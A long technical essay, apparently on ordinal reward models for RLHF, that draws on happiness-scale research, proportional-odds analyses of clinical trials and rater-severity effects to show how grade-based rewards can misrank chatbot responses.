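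An ordered probit with a common spread would rank A first, because it uses a single number for the difference between the responses and A leads at all four thresholds. So two ordinal models, fitted to the same ten percentages, assign the higher reward to different responses.

### Bond and Lang's argument

Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The sad truth about happiness scales* that nearly all comparisons of average happiness are this fragile. According to Kaiser and Lepinteur, Schröder and Yitzhaki had already shown that relabelling the grades can reverse some regression results. Bond and Lang extended the problem to the latent scores.

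They start from the usual assumption of threshold models, that an answer shows only the range in which a person's latent happiness lies. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that everyone uses the same thresholds, although they doubt it.

Their next premise is that happiness has an order but no natural unit. If we stretch the latent scale and move the thresholds along with the scores, the model predicts the same answers. Averages can therefore reliably rank two groups only if the ranking stays the same under every such stretching. This requires one group to have at least as large a share as the other above every latent score, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

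Fabian et al. (2024) distinguish the argument that grades carry only order from the argument that latent scores can vary within a grade. The sign condition described earlier, which compares the shares above each cut, addresses only the first. A and B meet this condition but still fail dominance on the latent scale.

Without an assumption about the shape of the distributions, establishing dominance takes extraordinary data. On a three-point scale, group 1 certainly ranks above group 2 only if

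- nobody in group 1 gives the lowest answer,
- nobody in group 2 gives the highest answer, and
- the share of group 1 giving the highest answer is at least the share of group 2 giving the middle one.

The end categories have no outer limit, so one person in the wrong one could be arbitrarily happy or unhappy. The last condition covers the case where, within the middle category, everyone from group 1 is at the bottom and everyone from group 2 is at the top. A and B fail the equivalent test for five grades because 63 per cent of raters gave B the top grade.

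Researchers therefore assume a shape, usually the normal curve. If the two groups have means m₁ and m₂ and spreads s₁ and s₂, their cumulative curves cross at

crossing point = (m₂s₁ − m₁s₂) / (s₁ − s₂)

The two groups' cumulative distributions cross at a finite point whenever their spreads differ, so neither group dominates. The same holds for the logistic curve and every other distribution defined by a centre and a spread. In large samples, two estimated spreads are almost never exactly equal, so the estimated distributions almost always cross. A statistical test that fails to find a difference in spread cannot show that the difference is zero.

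Bond and Lang also give a recipe for the reversal. Replace each latent score h with exp(ch), where c is positive. This stretches the top of the scale and favours the group with the larger spread. Replacing h with −exp(−ch) stretches the bottom and favours the group with the smaller spread. Both preserve the order of the scores. For normal scores, the new averages are

exp(cm + c²s²/2) and −exp(−cm + c²s²/2)

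Setting the two groups' averages equal gives the constant at which the ranking flips:

c = |2 × (difference in means) / (difference in variances)|

For A and B, the means differ by 0.5 and the variances by 8, so c is 0.125. With any larger c, A again has the higher average under −exp(−ch). The stretching needed is slight, since at c = 0.125 each segment between thresholds is worth 88 per cent of the one below it.

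The transformation has to apply to each rater's latent score before averaging. Transforming the finished reward instead would leave the ranking unchanged.

Fitting a separate spread to each group can also produce strange results when more than half the answers fall in an end category. Bond and Lang's 2016 draft gives an example with two groups, each with 55 per cent "not too happy". The rest of the first group are "very happy", and the rest of the second are only "pretty happy". The first group looks happier, but its fitted mean goes to minus infinity. A normal curve can leave the middle category empty only if its spread is infinite, and as the spread grows, the mean has to keep falling to hold 55 per cent of the curve below the lower threshold.

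Reversing the example shows a danger for reward models. If 55 per cent of raters call a response good and 45 per cent call it bad, with nobody in between, the fitted mean goes to plus infinity. A response that 55 per cent call good and 45 per cent call fair gets a finite score. Most raters gave both A and B the top grade, so B benefits from a milder version of the same effect. Policy optimisation on such scores would favour responses that divide raters, as long as slightly more than half rate them highly.

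### Nine findings about happiness

Bond and Lang (2018) re-examined nine well-known findings in their empirical appendix. None of the comparisons met the conditions for ranking averages without assuming the shape of the distribution. Malaysia came closest, because none of its 1,300 respondents chose "not at all happy", but every other country had people in every category. Bond and Lang rejected equal spreads wherever they had the data to test for them.

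They then looked for the constant c that would reverse each finding. The unit of c depends on the survey, so they compared the resulting skewness with that of income and wealth in the United States. In the table, a negative constant stands for the −exp(−ch) form, which stretches the bottom of the scale.

| Finding when scores are normal | Reversing constant | Skewness required |
|---|---|---|
| Americans become no happier as national income rises | −0.68 | Less than income |
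| Moving out of a poor area makes people happier | 1.33 | Less than income |
| Married men are happier than never-married men | 0.32 | Less than income |
| Married women are happier than never-married women | −2.69 | Extreme |
| People living with children are less happy | −0.74 for men, −0.64 for women | Similar to wealth |
| American women have become less happy relative to men | −4.7 | Far more than wealth |
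| Disabled people are less happy | 1.41 | Far more than wealth |

The first row is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time, but populations do not become happier as they grow richer. In American surveys from 1973 to 2006, both the mean and the spread of happiness fell as income per head rose. A transformation that penalises spread therefore raises the richer years' average relative to the poorer years'. When the transformation's constant is about −0.68, the relationship between income and average happiness turns from negative to positive, and by −2.25 the positive relationship is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. Matching the skewness of American incomes would take a constant with a magnitude of about 2.10.

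Three further findings also change with c, though none has a single value at which it reverses. One is that a percentage-point rise in unemployment lowers national happiness 1.73 times as much as the same rise in inflation. The ratio drops to 1 at c = 0.375, and at c = 1.4 unemployment appears to make people happier. Another is that happiness is U-shaped over the life cycle, but in Italy and the Netherlands the U becomes a steady decline when the bottom of the scale is stretched. Country rankings are the least stable of the three. Nigeria ranks first of 59 countries at c = 1.72 and last at c = −1.72.

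Some findings in the table are more doubtful than others. Reversing the results for married women or disabled people requires a very odd scale, and Bond and Lang themselves find it easy to believe that disability lowers average happiness under a broad range of scales. In their 2016 draft, they also suggest narrowing the choice of scale with the "Tolstoy assumption" that unhappiness varies much more than happiness does. This would rule out stretching the top of the scale, which would also rule out the reversals for married men and for people who moved out of poor areas.

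### How much stretching is plausible

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept the mathematics behind these reversals but reject most of them. Relabelling can reverse the Easterlin result because higher national income made some "not too happy" Americans happier and some "very happy" ones less so. But when an effect has the same sign at every cut, they call a reversal "highly speculative", because it would require opposite effects hidden in the tails, which nobody has observed.

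On this view A should rank above B, since B leads only above the top threshold. But the objection is weaker here than in Kaiser and Vendrik's own data. They have in mind an extreme tail, and about three quarters of answers on the 11-point German scale they analyse fall between 5 and 9. For A and B, most of the ratings lie above the top threshold.

Kaiser and Vendrik also ask what a reversal implies about how people use a scale. Under an exponential transformation, each step is exp(c) times the size of the one before. With 11 categories and c = 1, the top step is more than 8,000 times the size of the bottom one.

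The experiments they cite suggest much more even steps. Van Praag asked 361 people to place five labels, from "very bad" to "very good", on a scale from 1 to 1,000. As fractions of the scale, the gaps between neighbouring labels were 0.11, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.20. Studer compared answers on a ten-point happiness scale with answers on a continuous slider. Apart from the rarely used bottom categories, each category was between 0.4 and 1.8 times as wide as the one below it.

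Scales with three answers may be less evenly spaced. Kaiser and Vendrik matched the American three-point happiness question to a ten-point question about life satisfaction and estimated that the upper step is 0.62 times the lower one. Reversing the Easterlin result with Bond and Lang's method needs a ratio of about 0.51, which is close to that estimate. A statistically significant reversal needs a much lower ratio. After correcting the standard errors for correlation between years, Kaiser and Vendrik put the required constant at −4.34 instead of −2.25, which means a ratio of 0.01.

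They then applied Bond and Lang's method to 557,999 answers from the German survey. The method could reverse the signs of the effects of income, unemployment, marriage, children and disability, but even the easiest reversal required each step on the scale to be about 3.2 times the previous one. As in Kaiser and Lepinteur's later work, the income needed to offset unemployment was much less stable than the signs. When neighbouring steps differed by a factor of 1.5, it ranged from about €93,000 to €274,000, depending on which end of the scale was stretched.

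The ranking of A and B flips when each step is 0.88 times the one below, which is well inside Studer's range. By the same standard of plausibility, anyone who accepts the normal curves would have to regard the ranking as undecided.

Developers who want to rely on Kaiser and Vendrik's defence would need evidence of how their own raters space the grades. They would also need a scale on which few responses reach the top, so that the observed cuts cover most of the distribution. Adding grades above the current 5 would help, as would asking raters to compare responses that both received a 5.

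### Medians in place of means

*Have Econometric Analyses of Happiness Data Been Futile?* (Chen, Oparina and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing medians, because they keep their order under every order-preserving transformation. The median of a normal or logistic distribution equals its mean, so an ordered probit with unequal spreads already estimates the median. Bond and Lang's own estimates of this kind agreed in direction with the original studies. Chen and colleagues conclude that all nine findings hold if "happier on average" means a higher median.

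Comparing medians keeps the ranking the same if the latent scale is stretched, but the ranking can still be wrong if the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. In the normal model, B's latent median is 1 and A's is 0.5, so B ranks higher under every increasing transformation of the scale. The grades alone show only that both medians lie above the top threshold. The order of the medians, like that of the means, depends on the assumption that the latent distributions are normal.

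Chen and colleagues also estimate medians without assuming any particular distribution. They assume that the median depends on the explanatory variables in a specified way, and find the best fit by searching over combinations of whole-number and continuous variables. Applied to the American happiness data, the method supported the Easterlin paradox. It is unclear whether such a search could be made to work for a neural network with billions of parameters.

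Ranking responses by a low percentile is also unaffected by stretching the latent scale, and would work better for reward modelling than ranking by the median when most grades are high. The 10th percentile of A's grades is 4 and B's is 2, so A's latent 10th percentile is higher whatever the shape of the curves, if raters share the same thresholds.

One drawback of a percentile is that it doesn't depend on how far the other raters are from it. Ranking by the median would put a response that 51 per cent of raters love and 49 per cent find harmful above one that everybody finds good. Estimating a low percentile also takes more raters than typical datasets have for each response, so the network would have to learn it by pooling similar responses, as it would the spread. In one of Bond and Lang's examples, two groups have spreads of 0.59 and 0.68, and distinguishing them at the 5 per cent level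 takes almost 500 people in each group.

### Response times

The missing information about the top category could come from how quickly people answer. Someone who is delighted with life says "happy" at once, while someone who is barely content hesitates. Psychologists call this the chronometric effect and have found it in many tasks, from judging which of two lights is brighter to choosing between snacks. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses it to compare people who gave the same answer.

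Their method works best with two possible answers. Suppose that answers get faster as the latent score moves away from the threshold, and that the relationship between distance and speed is the same in both groups. Group 1 then dominates group 2 if, for every time limit t,

- at least as large a share of group 1 as of group 2 says "happy" within t, and
- no larger a share of group 1 than of group 2 says "unhappy" within t.

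The analyst doesn't need to know how distance from a threshold translates into response time, and ranking averages requires even weaker conditions. But in a middle category, moving away from one threshold means moving towards another, so response time is not very informative there.

Liu and Netzer tested the idea in an online survey of about 8,000 people, with seven questions on happiness, preferences, trust and politics. Some participants had two possible answers and others had three. The researchers adjusted each person's response times for general speed, using the time they took to report their marital status. After each answer, participants chose a finer one, such as "very happy" or "moderately happy". People who chose the more extreme refinement had answered the original question faster on average in all 28 comparisons, and 25 of the differences were significant at the 1 per cent level.

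Response times were enough to rank the social groups' averages in every comparison on attitudes to risk and on satisfaction with work and social life. They were enough in some comparisons on overall happiness, trust and politics, but often not in those on patience. With three answers, the method never produced a ranking, because the middle category always violated the conditions. Liu and Netzer suggest that a two-answer question with recorded response times may be more useful than a longer scale without them.

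*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) generalises the method for questions with two answers. It shows which features of the latent distribution an analyst can detect under each assumption about speed. An analyst who assumes only that answers get faster with distance from the threshold can detect any feature that survives all order-preserving transformations on each side of it. Assuming also that speed works the same way for both answers lets the analyst detect more. Benkert, Liu and Netzer used Liu and Netzer's survey to test whether extra income adds less to happiness as people get richer. The data were consistent with this pattern and clearly rejected the opposite one.

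Even perfectly measured response times might not settle whether A or B has the higher average. Suppose raters answer whether each response deserves a 5, and their latent scores follow the two normal curves. Counting all answers, yes leads no by 38 percentage points for A and 26 for B. Counting only the fastest answers, which come from raters at least 2 units from the threshold, yes leads by 6 points for A and 21 for B, still as percentages of all raters. Which response has the higher average then depends on how much stronger an opinion a fast answer reflects than a slow one, and response times don't measure this.

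Suitable decision times would also be harder to collect for reward data than for a survey. A rater may spend minutes reading a long answer and checking its facts, so the hesitation before grading is a small part of the total time. The interface would need to hide the question until the rater finishes reading, then time a single yes-or-no judgement. Logs that record only the total time per task would mostly measure length and difficulty.

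### Choosing an attitude to risk

Bond and Lang note that their result can also be read as keeping the scale of happiness fixed and changing how much weight society gives to the unhappy. The arithmetic is the same as when the scale changes. Under −exp(−ch), a loss at the bottom of the scale counts for more than an equal gain at the top, as it would for a policymaker who cares most about the worst off.

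Kaiser and Vendrik insist on separating the two readings, because how people use a scale is a factual question, while how much to favour the unhappy depends on values. They are right for survey research, but a developer who builds a reward has to answer both questions, since the reward determines what the policy will do.

Each response goes to a user whose reaction nobody knows in advance, so producing it is a gamble over latent scores. Economists use −exp(−ch) as a standard model of a gambler who dislikes risk, with c measuring the strength of the dislike. With normal scores, the gamble is worth the same as a certain score of

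mean − c × variance / 2

The table applies this to A and B. A negative c describes a gambler who likes risk.

| c | −0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Response B | 1.56 | 1.00 | 0.44 | −0.13 | −1.25 |

Using the average latent score as the reward means choosing to set c to zero. That choice might suit a brainstorming tool, because users can discard bad ideas and keep brilliant ones. A positive c makes more sense for medical advice, where one harmful answer can outweigh many excellent ones.

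Strong risk aversion also reduces the dependence on the unobserved tail, because −exp(−ch) never rises above zero, however much a rater loves the response. Suppose c = 1 and the thresholds are still −3, −2, −1 and 0. The worst case for A puts each of its latent scores at the bottom of its grade's segment and each of B's at the top. In the top grade, A's scores are then 0 and B's are infinite. Using the rounded percentages, in which nobody gives A a 1, A still has the higher average, −1.99 compared with −2.69 for B.

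c = 1 is implausible as a description of how people use grades by Kaiser and Vendrik's standard, because each step would be worth only 37 per cent of the one below. A developer can still adopt it as an attitude to risk, for the sake of the users who would have given B a 1, and that choice does not have to be justified by how raters space their grades.

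## Attributes that act differently at different grades

An ordered logit gives each response a single score, so anything that improves a response must raise its odds of passing every threshold by the same factor. This is called the proportional odds assumption, and unequal spread is one way it can fail. When it fails, a single score can hide that an attribute helps with some raters and hurts with others.

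### One push at every threshold

The odds of passing a cut are the probability of a grade above it divided by the probability of a grade at or below it. In an ordered logit,

log odds of a grade above k = s − θ(k)

If a worked example adds 0.5 to the score s, it multiplies the odds of a grade above each cut by the same odds ratio, exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The ratio is still the same at every cut with a larger network, because the text can affect the grade only through s. Afsharrad and colleagues' model of graded comparisons has the same restriction.

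Responses A and B violate the proportional odds assumption because the ratio of their odds of passing a cut changes from one cut to the next. A's odds are 19 times B's at the cut between grades 2 and 3, 4.4 times between 3 and 4, and only 1.3 times between 4 and 5.

Different attributes can also matter at different points on the scale. *An interpretable neural network-based non-proportional odds model for ordinal regression* (Okuno and Harada, 2023) gives the example of restaurant ratings, where hygiene may matter most at the low end and the wine selection at the high end. In chatbot ratings, factual errors might separate the 1s from the 2s, while wit might separate the 4s from the 5s.

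The effects can even have opposite signs, as with blunt humour in the earlier example. A bold version of an answer might get both more 5s and more 1s from raters than a plain version of the same answer.

| Percentage of raters above the cut | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain version | 90 | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Bold version | 75 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
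| Odds ratio, bold to plain | 0.33 | 0.64 | 1.56 | 3.00 |

Boldness triples the odds of a 5 and also triples the odds of a 1. An ordered logit fitted to these grades still gives boldness an effect of exactly zero, because the extra 5s cancel the extra 1s. A regression on grade numbers also gives zero, since both versions average 3.

*The proportional odds restriction* (Merkle, 2025) shows a similar cancellation in a sequential model of marital status fitted to American survey data. With one slope for both steps, time spent on email had almost no effect (−0.004). With separate slopes, people who emailed more were more likely to have stayed single (0.040) and less likely to have stayed married (−0.080). Neither separate slope was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so the example illustrates cancellation but is weak evidence about the effect of email.

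A model with shared thresholds also cannot fit graded comparisons when attributes act differently at different grades. Suppose 90 per cent of raters prefer an answer after its formatting is improved, and 90 per cent prefer one after a factual error is corrected, but 5 per cent call the first change much better and 50 per cent the second. With shared thresholds, equal shares preferring the new answer imply equal reward differences, and these imply equal shares of "much better", so no pair of reward differences fits both changes.

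### Cisplatin and nausea

*Violation of Proportional Odds is Not Fatal* (Harrell, 2020) analyzes nausea scores, on a scale from 0 to 5, for 219 cancer patients, 58 of whom received the drug cisplatin.

| Nausea above the cut | Between 0 and 1 | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without cisplatin, per cent | 73 | 49 | 41 | 27 | 18 |
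| With cisplatin, per cent | 88 | 76 | 71 | 50 | 24 |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

At the lowest cut, 51 patients on cisplatin had some nausea and 7 had none, which gives odds of 7.3. Among the others, 118 had some and 43 had none, which gives odds of 2.7. Dividing 7.3 by 2.7 gives the odds ratio of 2.7 in the table. The proportional odds model replaces all five ratios with one common odds ratio, estimated at 2.5 (a log odds ratio of 0.911).

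The common estimate is a poor description of the last cut, but it ranks the two groups very well. Pick one patient at random from each group. The chance that the one on cisplatin has worse nausea, counting a tie as half, is 0.647 when computed directly from the patient counts. Harrell also estimates this chance from the common log odds ratio b alone, using

1 / (1 + exp(−b / 1.52))

which gives 0.646. The constant 1.52 comes from more than 1,800 simulated datasets, many of which clearly violated proportional odds. Across them, the formula's straight-line relationship between b and the log odds of the chance accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in b.

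### The case for the average and the case against it

Harrell concludes that anyone willing to compare two groups by this chance should also accept the common odds ratio. The article opens with an argument from the statistician Stephen Senn about two statisticians who would split the same three-point scale at different places. Senn argues that someone who could accept either split can hardly object to a compromise between them.

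Senn's argument is a good defence when there are two groups to rank. But a reward model has to rank thousands of responses, and as shown earlier, their chances of beating one another can form a cycle that no set of scores reproduces. The argument also assumes that either split would be acceptable, which may not be true if the lowest grade means "dangerous".

Harrell concedes a similar point. A treatment can improve most outcomes, and so have a favourable common odds ratio, while increasing deaths.

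Critics add that the common odds ratio doesn't reveal how much each cut contributes to it. Turner, Bramante and Murray (2025), in *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes*, note that the maximum likelihood estimate has no explicit formula when proportional odds fails. They discuss weights that Clayton derived in 1974, which give the most precise average of the log odds ratios when the treatment has no effect:

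weight of cut k = (share with grade k + share with grade k + 1) × share at or below k × share above k

An ordered logit weights the cuts in nearly the same way when effects are small. For the combined grades of A and B, the formula gives the top cut 80 per cent of the total weight and the bottom cut less than 2 per cent. The weights depend on how often raters use each grade, not on how much the grade matters. If few responses get a 1, the attributes that cause a 1 have little influence on the fitted model.

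Turner and colleagues propose calculating the weights from the control group only, so that the treatment cannot change them. The resulting average does not change when an unused grade is added. In their example, the odds ratios at two cuts are 2 and 1.5, and both their average and an equally weighted one are 1.73. Adding an unused grade creates a third cut with a ratio of 1.5, which lowers the equally weighted average to 1.65 but leaves theirs unchanged. Their weights make the average transparent, but it is still insensitive to rare harms because rare grades get little weight.

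Long, Wiegers and colleagues (2025) take a position between the two sides in *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes*. They argue that the assumption is irrelevant for testing whether a treatment has any effect. If the treatment has no effect, both groups have the same distribution of outcomes, so every odds ratio is 1 and proportional odds holds automatically. But they think the assumption matters for describing an effect, and that no single number summarizes the effect faithfully when the assumption clearly fails.

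One example is RESCUEicp, a trial of surgery to relieve pressure in the skull after brain injury. The common odds ratio significantly favoured surgery, which reduced deaths. But there were signs that surgery left more patients in a vegetative state or severely disabled, and fewer surgical patients made a good recovery. Someone deciding whether to have the operation would want to know its effect on each of these outcomes.

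### Evidence from COVID-19 trials

Uddin, Bashir and Kahan (2023), in *Evaluating whether the proportional odds models to analyse ordinal outcomes in COVID-19*, examined how far common odds ratios depart from effects on the outcomes that matter most to patients. For example, in a hypothetical trial, treatment reduces deaths from 10 to 2.5 per cent, leaves the share of patients alive on a ventilator at 35 per cent and raises the share alive without one from 55 to 62.5 per cent. The odds ratio is 4.33 for survival and 1.36 for survival without ventilation, while the common odds ratio is 1.50. Detecting the effect requires 767 patients with the ordinal analysis but 326 with a comparison of deaths. If both of those separate odds ratios were 1.50, the ordinal analysis would require 764 patients and the comparison of deaths 2,526.

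Uddin and colleagues then searched for randomised trials in hospitalised patients, published from January 2020 to May 2021, that used a proportional odds model. They found 16 trials, with 38 analyses across different treatments and time points. For each analysis, they compared the common odds ratio with separate odds ratios for three outcomes.

| Outcome | Analyses in which the two differed by more than 25 per cent | Average odds ratio |
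|---|---|---|
| Alive | 55 per cent | 1.24 |
| Alive without mechanical ventilation | 37 per cent | 1.12 |
| Alive and discharged | 24 per cent | 0.99 |

The common odds ratio averaged 1.03. It was 17 per cent lower than the odds ratio for survival, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3 to 29 per cent. The average differences for the other two outcomes could be due to chance.

Chance probably also explains many of the large differences in individual analyses. Half of the treatment comparisons had 323 patients or fewer, and relatively few of those patients died. Harrell (2022), in *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact*, simulated ten trials of 210 patients with a true odds ratio of 0.3 at every cut, and the estimates at individual cuts ranged from 0.13 to 1.00. Uddin and colleagues could not say how many of the differences above 25 per cent are due to chance. Their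 average gap for survival is better evidence, although it comes from only 16 trials.

### Checking the assumption

Selman and colleagues reviewed 144 trials with ordinal outcomes, published in four leading medical journals between 2017 and 2022. Of the 64 that used a proportional odds model, 44 reported checking the assumption. Thirteen used a likelihood ratio test, which fits a second model whose effects can vary between cuts and compares the two fits. Ten used the Brant test, which fits a separate logistic regression at each cut and compares the coefficients. Another ten used a score test, which estimates whether letting the effects vary would improve the fit, without fitting the second model.

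These tests often miss violations in small samples. Investigators tested the assumption in 6 of the 16 COVID-19 trials and never rejected it. Yet in those 6 trials the common odds ratio understated the effect on survival by even more, an average of 27.5 per cent.

In large samples, by contrast, a test can reject proportional odds even when the odds ratios barely differ. *Body roundness index and self-reported oral health among US adults* reports such a rejection (p = 0.011), although the odds ratios at the four cuts ranged only from 1.065 to 1.099. A reward-modelling dataset with tens of thousands of labels would produce many harmless rejections like this.

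Results can also differ between groups of raters. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) applied the Brant test to two sets of models, each fitted separately to ratings by Democrats and by Republicans. Only one of the four tests, on a model for Democrats, rejected the assumption (p = 0.04), which is weak evidence of a violation.

Long and colleagues recommend plotting the odds ratio at each cut with its confidence interval. They also warn against using a test of proportional odds to choose the main analysis. In their simulation, switching to a chi-square test whenever proportional odds failed raised the false positive rate from 5 to 8 per cent.

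A developer could make this kind of plot for an attribute like length or humour. A change in the sign of the attribute's effect between cuts would be more worrying than a small p-value.

### Separate effects for each threshold

The most direct remedy gives each cut its own weights:

log odds of a grade above k = w(k) · x − θ(k)

Here x is the language model's representation of the response, and w(k) · x is the weighted sum of its entries. If w(k) is the same at every cut, the model is the ordered logit. A partial proportional odds model lets the weights vary between cuts for some attributes and keeps them equal for the rest. A constrained version makes the varying weights follow a preset pattern, such as rising in equal steps from one cut to the next.

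If every attribute's effect can vary at every grade, the model needs as many parameters as the softmax classifier and loses most of its ordinal structure. Selman and colleagues note in their review that reordering the categories would hardly change the fit.

Separate weights can also produce impossible predictions. Suppose x measures vividness, the log odds of a grade above 3 are 1 + 0.2x, and the log odds of a grade above 4 are 0.7x. At x = 1, the model predicts that 77 per cent of grades are above 3 and 67 per cent are above 4. The two lines cross at x = 2. At x = 4, the model predicts that 86 per cent are above 3 and 94 per cent are above 4, so the predicted probability of a 4 is −8 per cent.

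Tutz and Berger (2020) warn in *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* that this can happen when new cases have more extreme values than the fitting data. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such cases. If vividness raises the reward, the policy will produce text more vivid than any the raters saw.

Neural network researchers have found several ways to keep the probabilities in order. *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation* (2019) shares one list of weights across all the cuts, which brings back proportional odds. Shi, Cao and Raschka (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities*, predict the chance of passing each cut given that the response has passed the one before. If these chances are 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.50, multiplying them in turn gives probabilities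 of 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.34 of passing each cut. These probabilities can never rise from one cut to the next, because no factor exceeds 1. This is the sequential model described earlier, with separate weights at each step. Shi and colleagues report that their method predicted substantially better than shared weights on tasks such as guessing age from a photograph.

Another option is to let the thresholds depend on the response. *Deep and interpretable regression models for ordinal outcomes* (2020) does this and transforms the network's outputs to keep the thresholds in order. Okuno and Harada use a small network to vary each attribute's weight smoothly along the scale, and their training method keeps the probabilities in order within a chosen range of inputs.

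Tutz and Berger argue that two numbers per attribute are usually enough. The first moves the score, as in an ordered logit. The second widens or narrows the gaps between thresholds, which pushes grades towards the middle or the ends of the scale. In the bold example, the first number would be zero and the second would narrow the gaps.

The idea was tested on a survey in which 2,225 people in the Naples area graded how safe they felt in the streets, from 1 to 10. The proportional odds model had 18 parameters, the two-number model 27 and the fully flexible model 90. The two-number model fitted significantly better than proportional odds (p < 0.0001), but the flexible model's 63 extra parameters did not significantly improve the fit further (p = 0.16).

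### What the extra flexibility costs

*Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials* (Selman, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches in 162 simulated scenarios, with 1,500 to 10,000 patients and 3, 7 or 11 outcome categories. When proportional odds held, the proportional odds model gave the most accurate estimates. When the treatment affected only the highest cut, and there were many categories and a large effect, the model's 95 per cent intervals for that cut almost never contained the true value. The intervals from the partial models that let the effect differ at this cut contained it 94 to 96 per cent of the time.

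Separate logistic regressions, one per cut, did about as well as the unconstrained partial model. They were also more reliable on data from a real COVID-19 trial, where the partial model gave strange estimates for categories with few or no patients. The constrained model was the most precise when its preset pattern was correct, but researchers rarely know the pattern in advance. With three categories, the choice of model mattered much less.

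Harrell points out that an unbiased estimate for one cut can be less accurate than a biased common estimate, because it uses less information. In a dataset of 148 patients, the common odds ratio was more accurate for a typical cut unless the true common and cut-specific odds ratios differed by a factor of more than about 1.5. At the highest cut, where data were scarce, the factor was 2.8. These factors shrink as the dataset grows, so the case for separate effects is stronger with 100,000 labels than with 1,000.

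Harrell prefers a partial model that penalises differences in effects between the cuts. The penalty's influence is strongest when data are scarce and shrinks as they accumulate. In simulations with 100 patients per group and unequal true effects, a moderate penalty reduced the typical error at the lower cut from 0.358 under strict proportional odds to 0.303. Removing the penalty gave 0.308, so most of the gain came from letting the effects differ. Penalties of this kind lower the variance of the estimates, but Selman and colleagues found that they also biased the estimates for individual cuts.

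When one attribute violates the proportional odds assumption, the estimates for other attributes can still be accurate. Harrell simulated a patient characteristic that tripled the odds at the three lower cuts and divided them by three at the upper cuts. Assuming proportional odds for this characteristic changed the estimated treatment effect only from −0.98 to −0.93, when the true value was −1. But the characteristic was equally common in both treatment groups. In reward data, attributes such as boldness and length often occur together, so an error in one estimated effect could bias the other.

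### Several outputs or a model of the worst grade

A reward model that relaxes the assumption would output four probabilities for a five-point scale, one for passing each cut. The optimiser still needs one number, so the developer has to choose a value v for each cut:

reward = v(1) × P(above 1) + v(2) × P(above 2) + v(3) × P(above 3) + v(4) × P(above 4)

The values act as the steps between relabelled grades, so they can change the ranking when an attribute has opposite effects at different cuts. The bold and plain versions tie when the values are equal. Doubling v(1) puts the plain version ahead, while doubling v(4) instead puts the bold version ahead. Turner and colleagues call this kind of aggregation inherently subjective. A single-score model also involves this choice, but the frequencies of the grades determine it by default.

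In existing reward models with several outputs, each output usually represents a different quality, not a different threshold. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) scores five qualities and takes their unweighted average, so high scores on four can offset a very low score on the fifth.

Models that predict a whole distribution of rewards come closer to capturing these effects. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) applies a risk-averse function to the predicted distribution, which lowers the reward of responses that divide raters. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) also argues for predicting distributions, but it focuses on the reward model's own uncertainty, which can be large even when raters agree.

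A simpler design keeps the ordered logit for overall quality and adds a classifier for the worst grade, 1. The reward is the ordered logit's score minus a penalty proportional to the classifier's predicted probability of a 1. Because the classifier has its own weights, it can learn that boldness raises this probability even if boldness has no effect on the overall score. The two models may give different probabilities of a 1, but this doesn't matter if the developer uses only the classifier's.

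As with the softmax classifier, the model has few examples of a rare grade to learn from. One way to make better use of them, suggested by Harrell's penalty, is to start from the ordered logit's prediction for the lowest cut and learn only a penalised correction to it. Developers can also ask raters to grade more of the responses that seem likely to get a 1, as long as they correct the predicted probabilities for the oversampling.

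## Raters who use the scale differently

A threshold model with one set of thresholds assumes that all raters use the same rule, called the reporting function, to turn latent judgements into grades. In practice, one rater may give a 4 where another with the same judgement gives a 5. When reporting functions differ, a reward model can overestimate the quality of responses graded by lenient raters.

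### Severity, spacing and values

A rater's severity is the position of their thresholds as a group. Suppose a lenient rater's thresholds are at −3, −2, −1 and 0, and a strict rater's are each one unit higher. If both judge a response to be worth 0.5, the lenient rater gives it a 5 and the strict rater gives it a 4.

Spacing is the distance between the thresholds. A rater whose thresholds are close together gives many 1s and 5s, while one whose thresholds are far apart gives mostly middle ratings. In *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022) simulated five threshold patterns on a five-point scale. A latent value of 2.5 became a 3 under one pattern, a 4 under two and a 5 under the other two.

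Raters can also value different things. If one likes brief answers and another likes thorough ones, they have different latent scores for the same response, and adjusting thresholds cannot reconcile them. Apart from noise, severity and spacing cannot change how a rater ranks two responses, so two raters who consistently rank the same pair in opposite orders must value different things.

### When pooled grades mislead

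The next table shows an ordered logit applied to the lenient and the strict rater. Both raters value one response at 0.5 and another at 1.

| Average grade | Weaker response | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 4.33 | 4.55 |
| Strict rater | 3.74 | 4.06 |
| Both raters | 4.04 | 4.31 |

If both raters grade both responses, the better response scores higher. If the lenient rater grades only the weaker response and the strict rater grades only the better one, the weaker response scores higher, 4.33 to 4.06. A pooled ordered logit also ranks the weaker response higher, because the strict rater's grades for a response worth 1 look exactly like the lenient rater's grades for a response worth 0.

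Developers might send medical questions to doctors and casual ones to crowd workers. If the doctors grade more strictly, the reward model may learn that medical answers are poor. This error does little harm when the model compares two answers to the same medical question, but it distorts rejection sampling from a pool of answers to all prompts.

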